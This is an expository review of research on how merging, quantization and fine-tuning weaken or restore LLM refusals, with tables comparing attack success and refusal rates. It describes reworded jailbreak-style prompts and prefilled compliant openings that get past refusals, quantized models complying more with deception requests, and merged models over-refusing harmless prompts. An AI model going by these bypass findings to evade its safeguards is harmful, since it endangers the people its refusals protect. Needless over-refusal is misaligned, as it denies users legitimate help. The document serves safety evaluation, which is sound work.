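Most of the weakness was there before the merge, but the standard fixed-prompt test had missed it. Before anyone added a math skill, Gemma refused almost everything in that test but complied with 64% of the reworded requests. Qwen2.5-7B was also no more resistant before merging than after.

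Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception, because its rate on reworded requests rose from 54% to 70%. But that is a difference of only eight requests out of 50, and its rate in the adaptive search fell from 20% to 10%. These results don't establish whether merging made the model easier to break.

A developer can't rely on a single strong test either. In the adaptive search, the unmerged Gemma complied with none of the requests, even though rewording got past its refusals most of the time. Ma and colleagues think the search, with its small fixed budget, worked poorly on that model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining automated metrics and benchmarks with adversarial testing to check a merged model. The comparisons above show that the unmerged original needs the same tests, because otherwise a developer may blame the merge for a weakness the merged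 model inherited.

### A refusal specialist and a harm-grading specialist

Safety involves several skills, and merging can preserve one while destroying another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two specialists from Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model. One learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and to answer harmless ones. The other learned from about 9,000 medical prompts to rate a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 3.

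The team merged the two models with equal weight. To test whether the unequal amounts of training data explained the outcome, they also retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The table shows the percentage of prompts graded correctly and the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Graded correctly | Refused | Graded correctly, equal data | Refused, equal data |
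|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the main experiment, every merged model kept most of the refusal behavior but almost none of the grading ability. The merged models also refused 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

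Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the updates. In every layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. But they still had opposite signs at individual weights, and the refusal vector's sign prevailed in 73.5% of those conflicts. TIES and DARE-TIES then discarded the updates with the other sign, as in the code and refusal example above.

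This account fits the near-total loss under TIES and DARE-TIES. It fits linear averaging less well, because averaging halves both vectors regardless of length. Grading might need more than half of its update to work, whatever the other model contributes. The researchers could test this by adding half of the grading vector to the original Gemma without the refusal specialist, but they don't report that experiment.

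The equal-data control also only partly supports the explanation. Training on fewer examples left the refusal vector with far fewer large changes, so grading should have recovered if size was the main cause. It recovered somewhat under DARE-TIES, to 20%, but that merge lost most of its refusals. Under the other three methods, grading stayed the same or got slightly worse.

Choudhary and colleagues still read the control as support for their explanation, partly because the DARE-TIES result reversed, with more grading and less refusal than any other merge. They also found that in the main experiment, linear averaging and TIES had mostly damaged attention heads (small components within each layer) that only grading needed. With equal data, this imbalance largely disappeared. But they acknowledge that the retrained specialist was also worse at refusing before the merge, so the control changed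 both the size of the update and the strength of refusal. A cleaner test would scale the two original vectors to the same length before merging.

The paper's subtitle, *When Refusal Overwrites Recognition*, overstates what the experiment shows. A score of 0.6% is far below what guessing among the four grades would give, so the merged models were probably refusing or replying in some other form instead of choosing a grade. The original Gemma scored 0.3% on the same test. Earlier studies of harmfulness directions found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful without its reply showing it. Researchers could train a probe on the merged models' activations to test whether the models still distinguish degrees of harm.

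Cohere built its Command A model by merging specialist models in areas such as code, reasoning and safety (*Command A*, 2025). It used linear averaging because more complex methods did not significantly improve the results. Giving one specialist more weight usually improved performance in its own area, but the damage to other areas was much harder to predict. Cohere therefore left out one specialist at a time to find the ones that harmed others. It also included a little data from other areas in each specialist's training to keep the specialists compatible.

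After merging, Cohere trained the model further on high-quality examples and human preferences. It reports that this last stage did more than any other to make the model respond safely and helpfully.

### Merging as a repair

If merging with an unsafe specialist can weaken refusals, merging a damaged model with a safe one might restore them. Three methods do this in different ways.

The simplest averages a fine-tuned model with its own earlier version. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use the formula

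θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after

This applies the fine-tuning at partial strength and needs no safety data. The researchers chose λ by performance on the new task, and the best values were around 0.5 to 0.6.

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, changes only some layers. It needs an extra model that someone has fine-tuned on safety examples, of which 2,500 or fewer are enough. For each layer, it first calculates V, the chat model's weights minus those of its pretrained base, as an estimate of what safety training changed. It then measures how closely the layer's fine-tuning update follows the same directions:

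ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ΔW is the change fine-tuning made to the layer, and multiplying it by C emphasizes the part along the directions in V. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces ΔW with a weighted average of ΔW and the safety model's update for that layer. Otherwise, it leaves the layer alone. V also contains everything else chat training taught the model, such as following instructions, so a low ρ doesn't prove that a layer has become unsafe.

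The third method, MergeAlign, is for specialists that had little safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) added two task vectors at full strength to the pretrained Llama-3-8B, one from a medical or financial specialist and the other from Meta's chat version of the model.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, with the task score in parentheses. The three papers used different requests and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

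| Method and task | Safe chat model | Specialist | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, medical chat (Llama-3-8B) | 1.2 (0.52) | 38.9 (0.57) | 4.1 (0.57) |
| SafeMERGE, math (Llama-2-7B) | 5.0 (22.7) | 27.8 (27.4) | 7.5 (27.0) |
| SafeMERGE, math (Llama-3.1-8B) | 11.3 (73.8) | 28.3 (78.2) | 8.8 (78.5) |
| SafeMERGE, math (Qwen2.5-7B) | 14.2 (54.6) | 22.1 (77.0) | 10.1 (78.4) |
| MergeAlign, medicine (Llama-3-8B) | 0.7 (58.1) | 32.2 (61.4) | 0.3 (61.3) |
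| MergeAlign, finance (Llama-3-8B) | 0.7 (70.8) | 20.3 (74.5) | 0.3 (74.1) |

All three methods removed most or all of the increase in unsafe replies and kept nearly all of the new skill. Two of the SafeMERGE models were safer than the chat models they started from, presumably because the extra safety model added new refusals.

Simple averaging applied about half of the medical fine-tuning, yet only 8% of the increase in unsafe replies remained and the task score didn't drop at all. This is surprising because, if safety fell in proportion to the size of the update, about half of the increase would have remained. In this model, the new skill seems to have required much less of the update than the loss of refusals did.

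Mistral behaved differently in Ma's experiment. Applying 40% of its math update caused about 80% of the rise in attack success rate, so averaging would probably restore much less of its safety. Averaging also helped Gemma-2B less. After medical fine-tuning, it lowered the model's rate on one of Farn's two tests only from 4.8% to 4.6%. The merging method can also matter. On the medical Llama-3 model, SLERP and DARE left unsafe rates of 24.3% and 23.4%, compared with 4.1% for linear averaging.

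MergeAlign reduced some skills more than its average scores show. The financial specialist's accuracy on ConvFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, but a gain on another test offset most of that drop in the average. Thakkar and colleagues also applied the method to two Qwen2.5 specialists. The code model became safer with little loss of skill, while the math model became less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes.

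Another method designed to protect safety led to a similar loss of math ability. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports that merging Llama-3-8B with a code specialist produced a model that complied with 14.8% of harmful requests, compared with 21.5% for the original and 61.3% for the specialist. But when the same method added a math specialist, the merged model solved 52.4% of school math problems, while the specialist alone solved 79.0%.

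A later study independently supports repairing individual layers. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after fine-tuning on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. SafeMERGE brought the rate back toward its original level in under five seconds, with almost no change in medical accuracy. In one example, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations when asked how a nurse could secretly take controlled drugs, but the repaired model refused directly.

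The main results for the three repair methods don't cover over-refusal or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). They also come from fixed prompts, so they don't show how well the restored refusals hold up under pressure. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who used what they call SafeMERGE to repair a Qwen merge that had lost many of its refusals. Compliance on fixed prompts fell from 46% to 17%, slightly below the unmerged model's 20%. But when requests were reworded, the repaired merge still complied 74% of the time, about the same as the unmerged model's 76%.

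Their version differs from Djuhera's published method, SafeMERGE. It resets the layers whose changes overlap most with refusal-linked directions, while SafeMERGE intervenes in the layers that follow the safety directions least. It also adds nothing from a separately trained safety model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SafeMERGE itself would perform under pressure, but it does show that a repair can restore a model's ordinary refusals without fixing the original model's weakness to rewording.

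## Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits

Quantization doesn't train a model on anything new, so any change in what the model refuses is a side effect of rounding. Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. In one 2026 study, the refusal rate for harmful requests was more than 50 percentage points lower in some 4-bit copies than in their originals, while in another study a 4-bit copy refused more often than its original.

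### Rounding to 16 levels

A quantization program splits a model's weights into small groups, often of 32 to 128. For each group it stores an offset z, here the smallest weight, and a scale s, which is the gap between neighboring levels. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding step as

Q(w) = s × round((w − z) / s) + z

A 4-bit format has 16 levels, with 15 gaps between them. If a group's four weights are −0.30, −0.07, 0.11 and 0.45, they span 0.75, so each gap is s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

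| Original weight | (w − z) / s | Stored level | Rounded weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The file keeps only the level numbers, plus one scale and one offset per group. If a group has 64 weights and the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the last weight here were 1.20, the gap between levels would double to 0.10. In two models with 3 billion parameters, Kaya found that the rounding error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the size of the matrix.

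GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In level names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, the number after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find which inputs to each layer matter most, then rescales the weights so that rounding causes less error on those inputs. GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far.

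### Good text quality with fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar examined whether developers can skip testing a quantized model's refusals if it still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, including six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, seven levels of GGUF, and quantized copies made with AWQ (five) and GPTQ (six).

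Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its text quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Quality in the table is BERTScore, which rates how close a reply's meaning is to that of a reference answer. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
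|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The GGUF builds with more bits did much better. At Q4_K_M and above, the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points according to the study's judge, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, although one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the study's wider set of safety checks. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

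The judge's labels show smaller refusal losses than the table does. By the judge's count, AWQ builds changed by at most 56.8 points, GPTQ builds by at most 51.4, and Q3_K_S builds by at most 8.2. On that measure, the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B wouldn't qualify as a hidden danger. Kadadekar reports that relabeling with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the nine classifications. That is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure, but given the results from both judges, the largest losses are unlikely to be a labeling error.

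Oddly, though, rounding raised Llama-3.2-1B's text quality score by 8 points. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others. If those programs format prompts differently, that could both raise quality scores and lower refusals. The paper doesn't report how the same unquantized model behaved in each program, so some of the drop in refusals might come from the software rather than the rounding.

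### Pooled correlations

Even a strong correlation between quality and refusal across many models can mislead a developer looking for reassurance, as in this invented case.

| | Quality before | Quality after | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

Across all four pairs of scores, the correlation between quality and refusal is 0.94, mostly because model A scored higher than model B on both. When model B was quantized, its quality rose but its refusals fell, so it would have been a mistake to approve the quantized copy based on the pooled correlation. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

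For each of six models, Kadadekar calculated 36 correlations between a quality measure and a safety measure. Every one of the 36 was positive in some models and negative in others. For BERTScore and refusal, the split was three against three. Chance would usually produce such a split, because if quality and refusal were unrelated, all six models would agree on the sign only about 3% of the time. The splits are therefore good evidence that quality does not reliably predict refusal, but weak evidence that the true relationship is positive in some models and negative in others.

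### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya studied three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Before collecting data for the main tests, Kaya wrote the tests down in a private repository rather than a public registry. The 4-bit versions of the models used the standard format of MLX, a framework for Apple computers.

In one setting, each model received 400 harmful prompts written in the style of real jailbreaks (requests worded to get past refusals) and started the reply itself. In the other, it received 562 plain harmful requests with the first few words of a compliant reply already written. The table shows the change in compliance rate from each original model to its 4-bit build, in percentage points.

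| Model | Model begins its own reply | Compliant opening in place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only two of these shifts, −10.3 for Llama and +6.2 for Qwen2.5, were statistically significant. Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits, while its 8-bit version stayed within 1.3 points of the original.

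Rounding Llama to 4 bits made it more likely to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 4-bit build refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5% for the original, though this comparison was not part of the registered plan. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. A standard index called d′ measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, regardless of its overall tendency to refuse. If every harmful prompt that Llama didn't fulfill counts as a refusal, d′ is 1.44 for the original and 1.42 for the 4-bit build.

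Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way. With the compliant opening, it produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error, from 6 to 33 points. Without the opening, the rate on the same requests rose only from 1.6% to 4.3%. The 4-bit version also appeared to refuse fewer ordinary harmless requests, 19.6% instead of 26.0%. That would fit a general drift toward compliance, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

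The Qwen3-4B results show how small test sets can mislead. On 200 development prompts, the model's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant. If the study had used only the development set, it would have reported a third large shift.

### Whether the pattern of the error matters

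Perhaps any change to the weights as large as the 4-bit rounding error would have made Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5 refuse less. Kaya tested this by making models with artificial errors. For every weight matrix, Kaya took the real rounding error and flipped its sign, shuffled it within each group of 64 weights, replaced it with random noise of the same overall size, or scaled it to half or double.

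The second column below shows each treatment applied to the four-weight example from earlier. The other columns show the change in compliance from the full-precision model, in percentage points, in the setting where each model had shifted. Each model had three shuffled and three random versions.

| Error added to the weights | Example | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0, 0.02, −0.01, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
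| Sign flipped | 0, −0.02, 0.01, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | 0.02, 0, 0, −0.01 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random | 0.012, −0.009, 0.004, −0.016 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half | 0, 0.01, −0.005, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | 0, 0.04, −0.02, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions of the error produced an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. If only the error's size mattered, they should have shifted each model in the same direction as the real error. Flipping the error's sign reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion.

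A simple approximation predicts this. For small errors,

change in compliance ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + g₃e₃ + …

where each e is the error in one weight and each g is how strongly compliance depends on that weight. Flipping every e flips the sum, and halving every e halves it. With random errors, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the average over many random versions is close to zero. A real rounding error produces a shift if its pattern happens to line up with the g values, and nothing in the number of bits determines whether it will.

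The evidence has some weaknesses. Neither sign-flipped result is significant by itself, although each differs clearly from the result with the real error. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, about half of the real shift, so part of that shift may come from having any errors of that kind. The size of the errors also matters, since individual artificial versions moved Llama by up to 7 points in one direction or the other. In both models, the real errors produced a larger shift than any of the six shuffled and random versions of the same size, but six versions give only a rough idea of how large a shift could arise by chance.

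Developers who check a quantized model by how well it predicts ordinary text can miss a change in compliance. The half-size error in Llama lowered compliance by 5.8 points but left the model's predictions almost unchanged. Damage to text prediction was also a poor guide to changes in compliance across formats. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that stores each weight as a tiny floating-point number, harmed Qwen2.5's predictions more than the standard 4-bit format did but left its compliance with the supplied opening unchanged. However, MXFP4 caused the model to run past the end of its reply and invent the user's next message in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts.

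### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Kaya also tested Q4_K_M on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and found no significant shift in either, which matches the small changes Kadadekar saw in that format. Part of the contrast arises because the hidden-danger category counts only losses of refusal, which excludes builds that refused more, such as the 4-bit Llama.

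The results conflict most on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original model. Kaya's AWQ build barely differed from the original, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied with jailbreak-style prompts 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and made their builds with different software. If each shift depends on the particular rounding error, two AWQ builds of the same model could behave differently.

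The sample text that GPTQ uses can also greatly change a build's accuracy. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) made two 4-bit GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B. The one that used Wikipedia as its sample text answered 53.1% of medical exam questions correctly, while the one that used exam questions scored 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

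The 60-point losses in Llama-3.2-1B look unusual next to the results of a third study. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters in NF4, a 4-bit format built into the widely used Transformers library. Llama-3.2-1B's failures to refuse rose by only 0.4 points on the 520 AdvBench requests. Kadadekar also took prompts from AdvBench, so neither the model nor the number of bits can explain the 60-point losses. The remaining possible causes are the particular AWQ and GPTQ builds, the programs that ran them, and the other prompts in the test.

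NF4 increased failures to refuse by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B, 9.8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6.2 in Gemma-3-1B, but hardly changed them in the Qwen2.5 models.

Errors in judging replies also explain some of the disagreement. Abbas and colleagues checked a common method that searches the start of a reply for 30 stock refusal phrases. On 90 replies labeled by humans, it found only a third of the refusals. The sample included some replies chosen because the method was known to misjudge them, but even without those it found only 60%. One model family used a curly apostrophe that wasn't in the phrase list.

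An error like this can create a false effect if quantization changes how a model words its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after quantization. If the phrase list catches 95% of the original model's refusals but only 70% of the more varied ones afterward, the measured refusal rate drops from 85.5% to 63% even though the model refuses just as often. Abbas and colleagues' corrected phrase detector recorded an average fall of 4.7 points in the refusal rate at 4 bits across their eight models. When they used human labels to correct for the detector's errors, they found that harmful compliance had risen by about 2.6 points. Some of the replies that were no longer refusals were not harmful.

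Kadadekar's data fits this concern, because the builds with the largest measured losses also opened their refusals in more varied ways. On the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from the phrase list and the judge differed by 65 points. Wording can't explain losses of over 50 points that also appear in a judge model's ratings, but it could explain much of a 12-point loss.

The most plausible explanation is that rounding, or the software around it, badly damaged a few builds in the first study, and that such damage is not typical of AWQ, GPTQ or 4-bit models in general. A developer can't tell from the format name whether a build is damaged.

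### Results at 8 bits

Studies disagree much less about 8-bit weights. Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.6 points at Q8_0, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. In the clinical study, the weakest of the five models refused 10.2% of harmful medical requests before rounding and 10.0% after.

Results are less predictable when a format rounds the activations as well as the weights. LLM.int8(), which rounds both, lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's rate of failing to refuse by 10.2 points. Abbas and colleagues also found that a model's answers in this format depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch, so the same question can get different answers depending on how busy the server is. NF4 didn't have this problem.

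*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemma-7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text after being quantized with SmoothQuant, another method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. Two automated classifiers scored the model as complying with 100% of harmful requests. A broken model can therefore get the worst possible safety score if a classifier counts nonsense as compliance.

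### Medical requests, deception and other languages

Twagirayezu and Mitra gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its refusal rate from 37.3% to 30.7%. This is a drop of 6.6 percentage points, or about 30 requests; the 17.8% degradation reported in the paper is a relative figure. The quantized model lost less than 1 point on two medical exams, so its exam results did not reveal the drop in refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at 4 bits.

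Refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the rounding. The study counted refusals by keyword, so it may have made the error described above. It also reports a 26.8% relative drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score on emergency cases, but that figure is based on 19 conversations that the model graded itself.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tests whether quantization damages some kinds of behavior more than others, using Qwen3-4B and 300 prompts per benchmark.

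| Qwen3-4B (%) | Original | 8 bits | AWQ | Plain 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |

At 4 bits, willingness to deceive rose by 11 points while the ability to follow explicit instructions held steady. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that rounding does more harm when a request is subtle or morally gray. That could be right, but they ran each test once and give no margins of error, and the increase in unsafe compliance amounts to 13 prompts. That increase does agree with Kaya's finding of a 3.8-point rise for a different version of Qwen3-4B on the same collection of unsafe requests.

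The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to become much less safe at 4 bits, with unsafe compliance rising from 56.7% to 77.6%, but much of that rise is probably due to lost competence. The share of replies that got stuck repeating themselves rose from 3% to 42%, and the model's score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

Refusals seem more fragile in languages other than English. Al Hakim and colleagues used the MultiJail prompts in English, Korean and Arabic and measured the percentage of safe replies.

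| Model and language | Original | 8 bits (LLM.int8()) | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

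With GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score fell 7 to 9 points in Korean and Arabic but barely changed in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop. But irrelevant and nonsensical replies didn't count as safe, so part of the drop may come from the model's weaker command of those languages rather than from its complying with more harmful requests. The GPTQ build of Llama also showed other damage, with its accuracy on an English multiple-choice safety test falling from 76.5% to 34.7%.

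### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In Kadadekar's list, AWQ losses fall from 62 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 23 in the 3-billion one and 16 in Mistral-7B. This hints that rounding harms bigger models less, but Mistral belongs to a different family, and in the NF4 study the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 lost far more refusals than the 135-million one.

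Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite a study in which models with 65 to 72 billion parameters kept their biomedical skills after quantization, but the study tested standard language tasks rather than refusals.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* provides direct evidence about refusals in a larger model, using a related technique. It rounds the key-value cache instead of the weights. The cache holds numbers the model stores about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, gave these results on 320 harmful requests.

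| Bits in the cache | Refusal rate (%) | Original refusals that became compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 | |
| 8 | 36.2 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 95.8 |

With the cache rounded to 3 bits, the average refusal rate was less than 2 percentage points below the original, but Mixtral no longer refused a third of the requests it had originally refused. New refusals elsewhere offset most of that loss. The much smaller Gemma-2-9B lost only 2.6% of its original refusals at 3 bits, so again, size alone didn't make refusals stable. Rounding the cache produces different errors from rounding the weights, so these figures can't replace a test of large models with 4-bit weights.

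### Quantizing with safety in mind

Ordinary quantization methods are designed to keep a layer's outputs, or the model's predictions, close to the original's. They give no special weight to refusals. Several teams have tried to design methods that do.

Wee and colleagues work in a demanding setting, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. Before rounding, their method adjusts how each layer scales and rotates its numbers so as to minimize

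L = L_pull − 0.75 × L_push

L_pull measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities are from those of the safety-trained chat model, over the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. L_push measures their distance from the pretrained base model's probabilities, over the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The formula subtracts L_push, so the method rewards distance from the base model on the tokens where chat training made the most difference. It needs only 128 passages of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts.

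On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% at full precision, 57.5% after rounding with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one. The new method thus recovered about half of the loss. For Qwen2-7B, it recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. The Llama score also comes from the best of five strengths of the push term, all tried on the same test. The other four scored between 58.1% and 59.0%. Choosing the right answer about safety is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, but the team also measured compliance with harmful requests for Qwen2-7B, and its method did best there too.

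*Q-resafe* (2025) instead repairs a model after quantization. This repair requires extra training on curated data, according to Wee and colleagues. *Q-resafe* tests safety by generating up to 49 replies to each request with varied sampling settings, a stricter check than the single reply per prompt used in most of the studies above.

Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and round only the rest. They score each weight by

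score = I_safe − β × I_gen

Each I is an average squared gradient, which estimates how strongly the model's loss depends on that weight. I_safe is computed from harmful requests and I_gen from ordinary instructions, and β, usually 1, sets the balance between them. The method adds a similar score for social bias before ranking the weights.

When they applied this to AWQ and protected 60% of the weights, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, was 7.3%, compared with 9.0% for standard AWQ and 9.7% for the original. Safe replies to the Korean prompts rose to 66.1%, compared with 9.6% for standard AWQ and 15.2% for the original. Preserving weights should bring a model closer to its original, so a score about 50 points above the original is unexpected. Rounding mainly the weights that serve general ability may have made the model more likely to refuse. The team found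 no loss of general helpfulness, but the main results don't include a test of over-refusal, which would help check this explanation.

Protection also uses up most of the space that quantization saves. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit build is smaller and usually keeps its refusals anyway. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits, and Llama then complied with 6.7% of HEx-PHI requests. This saves more space, but Llama complied with only seven fewer of the 300 requests than it did under standard AWQ, and the team tested this setting on only one model.

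## Training a safe chat model further on new domains

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on medical questions, legal tasks or code to make it better at that work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that such training can weaken refusals even when none of the examples are harmful. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on either Dolly or Alpaca, two similar sets of harmless instructions. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

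GPT-4 then rated the models' replies to 330 harmful instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies rated 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

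Safety fell most consistently on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. It generally fell further with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

### Medical questions and general instructions

Newer models lose refusals in the same way. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three harmless datasets: MedQA (medical exam questions), OpenOrca (general instructions) and GSM8K (math problems). The table shows attack success rates after training, in percent.

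| Training data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 35.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenOrca | 37.0 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| GSM8K | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |

Asif and Amiri don't give the original model's rates on these three tests. In a separate analysis, they report a 7% attack success rate for it but don't name the test. If the rate was similar on these three tests, refusal fell from about 93% to 62–67% after medical training and to 60–66% after training on general instructions.

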